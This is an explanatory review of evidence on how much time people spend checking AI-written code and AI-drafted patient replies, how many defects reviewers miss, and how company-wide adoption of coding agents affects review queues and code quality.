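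Companies that sell software tools have run most of the surveys about review. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers who answered in October 2025. Sonar sells software that checks code automatically, so it benefits if people believe manual checking is a burden. Of the developers surveyed, 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it takes less. The split is fairly even, although Sonar presents the 38% as evidence of a "verification bottleneck". Only 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before adding it to a project. The answers about effort are hard to compare because someone who rarely checks can truthfully report that review takes little effort.

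Harness, which sells a software delivery platform, surveyed 700 developers and managers in five countries. According to Computer Weekly's *Software developers shift to AI code reviewers*, 81% said they now spend more time reviewing AI-generated code, and according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*, 28% reported spending 30% longer on reviews. They may be spending longer because they have more code to review, so the time they spend on each line could even have fallen.

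*The Quality Tax* (Fuqua, 2026) repeats a claim that developers now spend 11.4 hours a week reviewing AI-generated code and 9.8 hours writing new code. It lists a survey by Digital Applied among its sources, but the figures are unconfirmed. Even if they are correct, they don't show how long checking code takes compared with writing it, because the two figures refer to different code. If the code that took 11.4 hours to review would have taken 40 hours to write, review took less than 30% of the writing time, even though developers spent more of the week reviewing than writing.

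### Estimating the missing half of the ratio

Each of these sources lacks at least one of the two times needed for a review ratio.

| Source | Time spent checking | Time to write the same code by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | About 9% of task time, on 44 recorded tasks | Known for whole tasks on average, but not for the part AI wrote |
| METR's follow-up | Not separated from the rest of the task | Known for whole tasks on average, but biased by the missing tasks |
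| Khojah and colleagues | Time spent looking at each passage | Not measured |
| Sonar and Harness | Developers' own impressions | Not measured |

The research organisation Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests. These were merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to produce by hand.

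That puts an upper limit on the review ratio for those days. If a contributor worked for eight hours and did all the checking, the ratio was at most about a third, even if they did nothing but review. The limit would be higher if colleagues also reviewed the code or if some of the work happened on earlier days. The limit doesn't show how many defects the checking found.

The limit depends on the accuracy of the models' estimates. In a test on only 34 samples in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's estimates. If the 24-hour estimate were three times too high, the work would have taken eight hours by hand, and a contributor who spent an eight-hour day checking it would have saved no time.

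## How many defects do reviewers miss in AI-written code?

In the experiments that report a figure, people failed to spot or fix about half of the errors in AI-written code. Basili and Selby's professionals missed a similar share in human-written programs, but the tasks were so different that the match may be a coincidence. None of these experiments tested the same people on both human-written and AI-written code with known defects, so they can't show directly whether AI code is harder to review.

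### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers. If a rater misses a bug, the training rewards buggy code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared paid raters with AI critics at catching such bugs.

Paid contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python, and put a subtle bug in it. In one example, ChatGPT's code created several separate lists, and the contractor changed it so that they were all the same list and adding an item to one would add it to the others. Contractors tried each bug on an AI critic, and if the critic caught it in all three attempts, they were supposed to make it harder to find. They also described each bug so that other people could judge whether a review had found it.

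Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, although the code was usually short. Even so, they caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The paper gives the catch rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the gap is hard to determine exactly.

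The choice of bugs should have favoured the human reviewers, because the contractors tried to exclude bugs that an AI critic found easily but not bugs that people found easily. McAleese and colleagues think people did badly mainly because their reviews were short and made few comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the Python library the code used, and some bugs were difficult. A project's own developers would usually know the libraries, so they might do better than hired reviewers.

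Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. According to OpenAI, reviewers with this help outperformed reviewers without it 60% of the time, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

The study also provides limited evidence about naturally occurring defects. Contractors had rated a large number of ChatGPT's answers as flawless, though most of these answers were not code. When a second contractor rated such answers without help, they gave a much worse rating about 6% of the time. When contractors reviewed answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and could read its criticism, they found a serious problem 24% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the flagged answers. At least 12% of all the "flawless"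 answers had a serious problem if CriticGPT flagged half of them, and at least 6% did if it flagged a quarter.

AI critics have improved enormously since 2024, so the AI half of this comparison is out of date. The human half probably isn't.

### Errors that AI models made themselves

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge *assertions*. An assertion is a short statement of what must be true at some point in a program, such as "this list is in order". If the statement is false, the program stops with an error. The study used real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead of planted bugs. Some researchers hope that developers can check AI code by reading a few assertions instead of the whole program, but this works only if developers can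 tell right assertions from wrong ones.

Each participant saw ten short functions, each with one assertion about its result. Half of the assertions were wrong. Participants accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Overall, they were right about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

One function takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the wrong assertion required [1, 1]. Of the people who saw this assertion, 10% noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the right assertion accepted it. This was the largest gap among the 26 functions.

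Participants rated their confidence at about four out of five whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study were also overconfident.

People who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, against 97 seconds for those who accepted it. People who suspect an error probably stay to confirm it, so this doesn't show that everyone should spend longer. In a follow-up study, ten programmers explained their thinking aloud as they worked. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a specific case in which it failed, but most of those times they were already suspicious. A reviewer who sees nothing odd may never try such a case. The programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, and in four of the other 38.

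This task was easier than ordinary review in one respect. The researchers pointed to a statement and asked whether it was correct, whereas a pull request reviewer first has to work out which lines might be wrong.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people, most of them students, to check and repair three small Java programs. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written the faulty parts. The researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make 12 errors of various kinds. They told only half of the participants that the code came from Copilot. Everyone had 20 minutes per program and could use Copilot.

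Participants who knew the code's origin fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs, and the others fixed 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. With only 14 people in each group, the result (p = 0.04) needs repeating. The study also counted only repairs, so a participant who noticed a bug but couldn't fix it counted as having failed.

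Knowing the code's origin seems to have made people work harder. The informed group reported more effort, spent 23% more time with their eyes fixed on the material, and fixed 29% more bugs. They also moved between parts of the code more often to see how they connected, although that difference could be due to chance. Khojah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra time people spent on labelled code was useful, but Tang's result suggests it may be.

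Of the 14 people who hadn't been told that AI had written the code, 11 said they never realised it. Labelling AI code therefore seems worthwhile, at least while much of the code is still human-written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reasonably points out that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change.

A team can test whether reviewers still catch defects by planting a few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this measure among its useful observations.

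### What expert maintainers let through

In METR's study of 296 AI pull requests, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automated tests, after METR corrected for inconsistent judgements. The four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, and knew their projects far better than hired contractors or students would. The changes were small, with the original human solutions averaging about 17 lines.

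METR needed the correction because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had actually merged. It therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. Without the correction, the average gap would have been 35 points.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose instead that they accept a share $a$ of good changes and a share $b$ of bad ones. If a share $q$ of all the changes are good, the overall acceptance rate $m$ is

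$$m = qa + (1-q)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

If $m$ is 34%, $a$ is 68% and $b$ is zero, $q$ is 50%, as in METR's calculation. If maintainers accept 10% of bad changes, $q$ falls to 41%. METR's correction therefore overestimates the AI models' performance if maintainers accept many bad changes.

METR has a little evidence on this, because its maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the automated tests. The changes covered 27 software problems, and the maintainers approved a change for only one problem. This is far better than the programmers did with assertions. But a maintainer who rejected a faulty change for its style would also count as having caught it, and these maintainers rejected almost a third of the good human changes. Faulty changes that pass the tests are also probably harder to recognise than ones that fail.

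The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. Some of the rejections may not reflect inconsistency, since the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. But they may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68%. Approval of a borderline change seems to depend a good deal on who reviews it and when.

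A detection rate also applies only to code that somebody reviews. If people review 70% of changes and find half the defects in those, they find only 35% of defects overall. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports higher review rates in open-source AI research projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. For accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%.

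### More defects, or different ones?

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared about 500,000 human-written functions with AI versions. The human code came from public GitHub projects. Three AI models each wrote their own version of each function from a short description. The researchers then checked the code with *static analysis* tools, which search for suspicious patterns without running the code.

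| Share of functions with a warning | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defect, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Possible defect, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Possible security flaw, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Possible security flaw, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

The results for ordinary defects varied by model and language. Security warnings were more common in AI code in every comparison, though the difference was tiny for Qwen-Coder's Python.

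A warning doesn't always indicate a bug. Almost half of the warnings about human-written Python code were for using parts of a program that programmers conventionally treat as private, which experienced developers often do on purpose. A common warning about AI-written code was that a function never used one of its inputs. This may be harmless, or the function may be ignoring something it should take into account.

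The comparison may also be unfair to the AI models, because the human code came from popular projects whose developers had time to fix mistakes, while the AI code was a first attempt. But the AI functions were also much shorter, with ChatGPT's Python functions averaging seven lines and the human ones 13. The AI versions may therefore have handled fewer unusual cases, and static analysis would often miss such omissions. The ChatGPT model dates from 2023, and the other two are also well behind current models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's coding agents.

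Even so, this is better evidence than the claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many bugs. That claim appears in the title of an article listed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The number comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits if people worry about AI code.

Counting the bugs that AI has added to real projects is harder. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that tries to recognise AI-written code to check two collections of known bugs. It attributed about 11% of the bugs in one collection and 6% in the other to AI, but nobody knows how often it was right. Judging whether AI code is buggier than human code would also require knowing how much of the code AI wrote. For example, if AI caused 10% of the bugs, its code was about twice as buggy as human code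 if it wrote 5% of the total, but less than half as buggy if it wrote 20%.

The evidence that AI makes different mistakes than people do is stronger. In Cotroneo and colleagues' Python data, the tools gave 13,419 warnings about command injection for ChatGPT's code and 2,243 for the human code. Command injection lets an attacker run commands on a computer by typing them into a program. The human code had 13,157 warnings about failing to check for unusual conditions, while ChatGPT's code had 1,539.

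This difference could help reviewers, because command injection follows a recognisable pattern, like the SQL injection that most reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study caught. But *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI security patches repeatedly contained a small set of weaknesses, including injection flaws, and that projects merged many of these patches anyway. Reviewers rejected other patches over minor issues, so they may have been focusing on the wrong problems.

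Some AI mistakes are strange enough to confuse people. In Tang and colleagues' study, Copilot wrote code that gave a lion feathers, and for another problem it copied the example answer into the program. One participant assumed the copied numbers had a special meaning. But another thought Copilot's bugs were easier to find than their own, because they wouldn't make the same mistakes themselves.

### Why reviewers miss defects

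AI code often looks good, which could make reviewers less suspicious. Eleven of Tang and colleagues' 28 participants praised the style or readability of Copilot's code, but the researchers didn't test whether bugs would have been easier to find in untidy code. Kaufman and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added plain-English explanations to some of the assertions. Accurate explanations didn't improve people's judgements. When explanations left out part of what the assertion required, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no explanation, but felt more confident. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy was only suggestive.

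Reviewers of AI code may also have no author to ask. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants complained that they couldn't ask Copilot why it had written something, as they could with a colleague. The study had no group with a human author available, so it can't show how many bugs reviewers miss for this reason. The person who submits AI code may not be much help either. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, people who learned a programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than people who learned it without AI, and the gap was widest for debugging. Reviewers need debugging skills, but the trial tested learning, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

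More direct tests of automation bias on code have mostly found evidence against it. If people trusted AI too much, telling them that AI wrote the code should make them less careful, but Tang and colleagues' informed participants fixed more bugs, and Khojah and colleagues' participants looked longer at the labelled code. However, in an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers who believed a machine had written a change shifted their attention from the code to the tests, which is risky if the tests are incomplete.

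Kaufman and colleagues' participants accepted 62% of the assertions when only half were right, which could be automation bias. But nobody saw the same assertions attributed to a human, so people may be just as ready to accept a colleague's work. All of these experiments also asked people to concentrate on checking for an hour or two, and someone who approves AI changes all day may become less careful.

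People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. None of these experiments tests whether the same is true of reviewers looking for defects. Every program in Tang and colleagues' study had bugs, as did every example in OpenAI's planted set, and half of the assertions were wrong. Real code changes probably contain defects less often. If the effect also applies to code, reviewers will catch a smaller share of defects as AI improves and defects become rarer.

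A lower detection rate would not cancel out the improvement from a better model. Suppose 100 AI changes contain 20 defects and reviewers find half of them, so ten get through. If a better model makes only five defects per 100 changes, fewer get through even if reviewers find none. But reviewers find far fewer defects per hour. At 15 minutes per change, they spend 25 hours on 100 changes with either model. With the older model, they find one defect every two and a half hours. If their detection rate falls to 30% with the better model, they find one every 17 hours or so.

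## What happens to review when a whole company adopts AI coding tools?

A developer who works faster with AI sends colleagues more pull requests to review, and METR's trial did not measure how long those colleagues spent on them. Company records can show what happens to reviewers, because the software that stores the code logs every submission, comment and approval. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but companies were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so other differences between them may explain the results.

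The largest dataset belongs to Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the activity of engineering teams. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used it to follow about 700 firms from January 2021 into 2026. The data included code activity on GitHub, calendars, the use of AI tools, and entries in Jira, a program in which teams list the work they have to do. Each piece of work is an *issue*, and a team resolves it once the code is running in the product. The study used resolved issues and completed projects as its two measures of finished work.

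### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

A before-and-after comparison would credit AI with everything else that changed in the same months. Chen and Stratton used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. In an invented example, developers at firm A make 10 pull requests a month before it adopts coding agents and 14 afterwards. Over the same months, developers at firm B, which adopts a year later, go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of the agents is

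$$(14 - 10) - (11 - 10) = 3 \text{ pull requests a month.}$$

This is right only if firm A would also have gained one pull request without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption would be wrong if firms tended to buy agents just as they began a big push for output, or if they changed their review rules at the same time.

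The study has two recent versions. The August version covers 718 firms, with data to March 2026. The November update covers 655 firms, with data to August 2026. It includes 720,542 developers, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the paper. The August review figures below come from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), and the November ones come from an essay, Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

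| Change after firms adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August data ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were resolving the same number of issues but larger ones. They trained a model to predict how long an issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change. As of August, agents appeared to have produced much more code without a detectable rise in finished work. The newest estimate suggests a modest rise in finished work, although firms still made about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolved.

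Coding assistants had much smaller effects than agents. They raised pull requests by 5% in the August data, an increase that could be due to chance.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar drop-off among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. They attribute this gap to human bottlenecks. But a release can contain any number of commits, so some of the gap may mean only that agents save their work more often or that each release contains more.

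### Did reviewers spend longer reading?

The 49% is almost certainly elapsed time, because none of Jellyfish's sources records when a reviewer is reading.

The November version divides the delay into waiting for a reviewer, which rose by 59.9%, and active review, which rose by 58.5%. (The total rose by 56.1%, less than either part, so either some other stage grew more slowly or the three estimates cover different pull requests.) Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms put into review rose by 43.4%, while the labour they put into coding fell by 22.7%. Review labour would have risen by about 115% if reviewers had spent 58.5% more hands-on time on each of 35.7% more pull requests, so active review probably includes hours when the author is making corrections or the reviewer is doing something else.

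The labour estimates also allow a guess at the hands-on time. Dividing 43.4% more review labour by 35.7% more pull requests gives about 6% more review labour per pull request. Coding labour per pull request fell by about 43%. If the pull requests would have taken as long as before to write by hand, the ratio of review time to hand-coding time rose by only about 6%. But the ratio of review time to the time people now spend coding with AI rose by 86%. Review would then take up a much larger part of the working week, mainly because coding had become so much faster.

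This calculation is rough because Chen and Stratton had to infer labour from logged events, and because the estimates for labour and pull requests both contain errors. But it shows that a 56% increase in elapsed time is compatible with a very small increase in the time people spend reading each change.

### How more requests create longer waits

A simple model of a queue shows how this can happen. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 requests a day and 6 arrive. If requests arrive at random moments and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from submission to decision is

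$$W = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}} = \frac{1}{10 - 6} = 0.25 \text{ days.}$$

In an eight-hour working day, that is two hours, of which 48 minutes are review and 72 minutes are waiting. The reviewers are free 40% of the time, but requests still wait because several sometimes arrive close together.

Suppose the team now adopts coding agents and requests rise by 23%, to 7.38 a day. The average elapsed time becomes 1/(10 − 7.38) = 0.38 days, or just over three hours, which is about 53% longer than before. All of the increase is waiting time, because each review still takes the same amount of work.

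That 53% is close to the measured 49% only because the example started with 6 requests a day. The same increase in requests can do no harm or a great deal, depending on how busy the reviewers already were.

| Requests a day before | Average time before | Average time with 23% more requests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 days | 0.16 days | 11% |
| 6 | 0.25 days | 0.38 days | 53% |
| 8 | 0.50 days | 6.25 days | 1,150% |

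A company's average may therefore hide a few teams whose queues have become unworkable and many that have hardly noticed a difference.

Adding reviewers should help a great deal. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14% after firms adopted agents. If that raised the team's capacity from 10 to 11.4 requests a day, the average time would return to 1/(11.4 − 7.38) = 0.25 days, cancelling the whole delay.

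In the real firms they didn't, perhaps because reviewers aren't interchangeable. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week. More reviewers elsewhere in the company would not have shortened that wait.

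### Why volume is not the whole cause

In the queue example, waiting rose by 88% while the reviews themselves took no longer, but in the November data active review lengthened almost as much as waiting did. More requests could also slow active review if busy reviewers take longer to answer each reply. Volume alone doesn't explain why the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from about 13% to 25% in the August data. Pull requests were no larger on average, so reviewers weren't finding more problems just because they had more lines to read.

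Returned changes also lengthen the queue. In the example, if reviewers sent back 13% of new changes, once each, the original 6 requests a day would be about 5.3 new changes and 0.7 returned ones. With 23% more new changes, and 25% of them sent back, reviewers would get about 8.2 requests a day. Each request would then take 0.54 days on average, more than twice as long as before.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence than the rise in returned changes. Pipeline Mag reports that AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes those, comments written by people rose by only about 4% per pull request. The tools are less likely to explain the rise in returned changes. They took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, so even if they had asked for changes every time, they would not quite account for a rise of 12 percentage points.

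In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, but stricter review rules could produce the same figures. The junior engineer also described a new requirement for senior approval of AI-generated code, which the company introduced after such code caused outages. Under such a rule, reviewers would send back more changes even if the code were no worse than before.

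Comparing AI-written and human-written changes directly avoids part of this problem. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that discussions on GitHub were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. Reviewers' comments led to a related change without further discussion 47.6% of the time for human-written code and 17.5% of the time for AI-written code. So the extra work seems to come partly from the AI-written code itself, or at least from the effort of getting an agent to correct it, though reviewers may also have held AI code to a higher standard.

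### Review and reliability in 3.52 million changes

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of AI and human code. The researchers, who work at Google, studied 3.52 million code changes made at a large company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's editing tools recorded which code AI had written as developers worked. Over the year, AI's share of the code with such records rose from 29% to 69%.

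The review results cover only C++ code. AI-generated changes received 1.92 times as many blocking threads (objections that the author must resolve before submitting the code) and 1.39 times as many comments in total. They also took 1.24 times as many rounds of review and 1.19 times as long to merge.

These ratios do not adjust for size, and the median AI change was 2.7 times as long as the median human change (89 lines versus 33). If objections rose in proportion to length, AI changes would have received 2.7 times as many blocking threads as human changes, but they received 1.92 times as many. Reviewers may have raised fewer objections per line of AI code because those lines had fewer problems, or because people read long changes less carefully.

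AI-generated changes caused about 1.3 times as many build failures, where the program can't be assembled from its code, as human changes did. But once changes were merged into the main code, developers reversed AI changes only about 0.9 times as often as human ones. This is reassuring because a reversal usually means that a serious defect escaped, though developers fix many escaped defects with a new change instead. The AI changes also contained a larger share of new code, which may be less likely to break something that people already use.

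Some inefficient code still passed review. Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew by about 31%, compared with 25% for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew by 36% and 25% respectively. The AI code made unnecessary copies of data more often and used the company's optimised libraries less. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review and whether such inefficient code survived it.

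Chen and Stratton's November data are consistent with reviewers catching most of the serious defects. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, although each developer was producing more code. Woodruff points out that bug reports don't measure outages, and that firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

### Companies where review became laxer

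Other companies have responded to the extra code by reviewing it less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one that told its developers to double their output with AI. After ten months, pull requests per person had nearly doubled. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

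The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This could mean that the missing comments had been mostly about style, that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or that the defects take longer to surface. With twice as many changes, a flat rate also means twice as many reversals.

Reviews that become more superficial after AI tools arrive may have been heading that way already. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after coding agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. A difference-in-differences comparison therefore gave no reason to attribute the change to agents.

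Awan's comparison is a good reason to be cautious about before-and-after figures from a single company, including the one that doubled its output, but it doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause. Developers in the comparison projects could have used AI without leaving a visible trace, or encountered it in other work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI projects by mid-2026 and treats that as a minimum. If both groups of developers were using AI, subtracting one trend from the other would remove some of AI's effect.

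Averages also call for caution because, in the same audit, the gap in human review rates between AI and other pull requests disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few people who submit many changes may account for most of the unreviewed code.

Awan found that reviews became faster and Chen and Stratton found that they became slower, but the two studies covered different settings and made different comparisons. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, where a colleague often has to approve a change before it can go ahead. A volunteer in an open-source project can often leave a request unanswered, and requests that nobody reviews may never enter the figures for review time. AI probably has no single effect on review speed. When more code arrives, an organisation can let the queue grow, move people from writing to reviewing, or accept less careful reviews, and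 organisations have made different choices.

### How reviewers cope

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large company, evidently Microsoft, and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review.

Among respondents who could compare reviewing before and after AI, 56% found it harder to keep up with the number of reviews and 22% found it easier. Forty-seven percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Sixty percent more often received changes that were too large. One interviewee said impatient authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

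These are impressions, and only about 9% of the people the researchers contacted took part. Each person saw only some of the questions, so most of the questions about changes since AI were answered by between 242 and 317 people. But the answers were mixed, whereas they might have been uniformly negative if only the most annoyed developers had replied. Respondents were evenly split on whether pull requests lacked evidence of testing more often or less often than before. And 47% said descriptions omitted necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often.

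That last result fits Awan's data, in which pull request descriptions became 77% longer after developers adopted agents. The longer descriptions don't seem to have made the code easier to understand. In the survey, 42% said they were spending more time on poorly explained changes, while 25% said the opposite, and 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify their own change. If an agent writes both the code and the description, the author can submit a well-documented change without understanding it, and the reviewer may be the first person who tries to understand it.

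Reviewers responded mainly by limiting what they reviewed. Fifty-seven percent had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 41% glanced at a change first to decide whether to review it fully, wait or skip it. Only 34% had set aside more time for review, although people who had tried this rated it about as helpful as being selective. Being selective makes sense if reviewers can tell where the risky code is. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

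Most respondents who had used AI for review thought it had improved the quality and speed of their work. But they found keeping up with the volume no easier than non-users did, and if anything slightly harder. Overloaded reviewers are probably more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools slow people down.

The most popular remedies move work back to the author. 27% of respondents named self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful changes to their team's practices, and 26% named giving reviewers more context about what the author was trying to do. Only 11% named assigning more people or hours to review. Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of these measures reduced defects or saved time overall. An author who spends 20 minutes checking an agent's code before submitting it may save a colleague 30 minutes, but those 20 minutes are still time spent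 on checking, and a company that measures only the colleague's time will miss them.

Chen and Stratton used their model to estimate how faster review would affect software output. If review continues at its current pace, they project that output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, they project a rise of 341.4%. A five-year projection for such a new technology could easily be far off, but a gap that large gives managers a strong reason to demand quicker approvals. Woodruff worries about how managers will get them, because elapsed review time falls when reviewers stop reading the changes as well as when teams make them smaller and easier to understand.

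## Does checking AI drafts save time in medicine and translation, and what gets through?

Doctors and translators write many short documents, often in software that logs every click. Researchers can therefore compare the time people take to correct a draft with the time they take to write a similar document themselves, a comparison that most of the code studies lacked. The correction times include fixing errors as well as checking for them, but they still show whether the draft saved time.

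### AI-drafted replies to patients

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages with 52 primary care doctors at UC San Diego Health. A random half received drafts immediately and the rest three weeks later, while 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered received none. Doctors could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

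With drafts available, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply (interval 5% to 41%). The time from beginning the reply to sending it fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. Before the trial, the typical message in one group took 26 seconds to read and 70 seconds to answer. For such a message, the estimates amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying, so the drafts saved no time overall.

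The replies were 17.9% longer, so doctors sent more text in about the same time, which is a benefit only if patients wanted it. Some doctors liked the warmer tone, but one called the drafts "too nice and wordy". One draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much.

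*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford. According to Physician's Weekly, the clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing didn't change.

Low use matters because people also spend time reading the drafts they reject. If each draft takes six seconds to read and clinicians use one in five, each draft they use has to save 30 seconds to make up for the reading. The problem is worse if the software also drafts replies to messages that don't need one. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 staff at a New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages received no reply. Suppose staff read every draft, answer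 20 of every 100 messages, and use four of the drafts. At six seconds per draft, each of those four would have to save two and a half minutes, which is more than a typical reply took in San Diego. The New York staff answered 6.76% sooner, but that is elapsed time, so it doesn't show that they spent less time on the work.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each AI draft a clinician would keep. Paid clinicians answered 300 real messages, and an AI model matched the content of their replies with drafts from three small AI models. The clinicians' replies matched 7% of the drafts' content, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinicians had written. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the matching share of the drafts to 15% but lowered their coverage of the clinicians' replies to 16%, so a clinician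 would have less to delete but more to add.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes from this research that doctors may spend longer editing replies than writing them. The overlap figures only weakly support this because they don't measure time. They count every difference as an edit, but a doctor might send a good reply unchanged even if they would have written it differently. They also give deletions and additions equal weight, though deleting a paragraph is usually much quicker than writing one.

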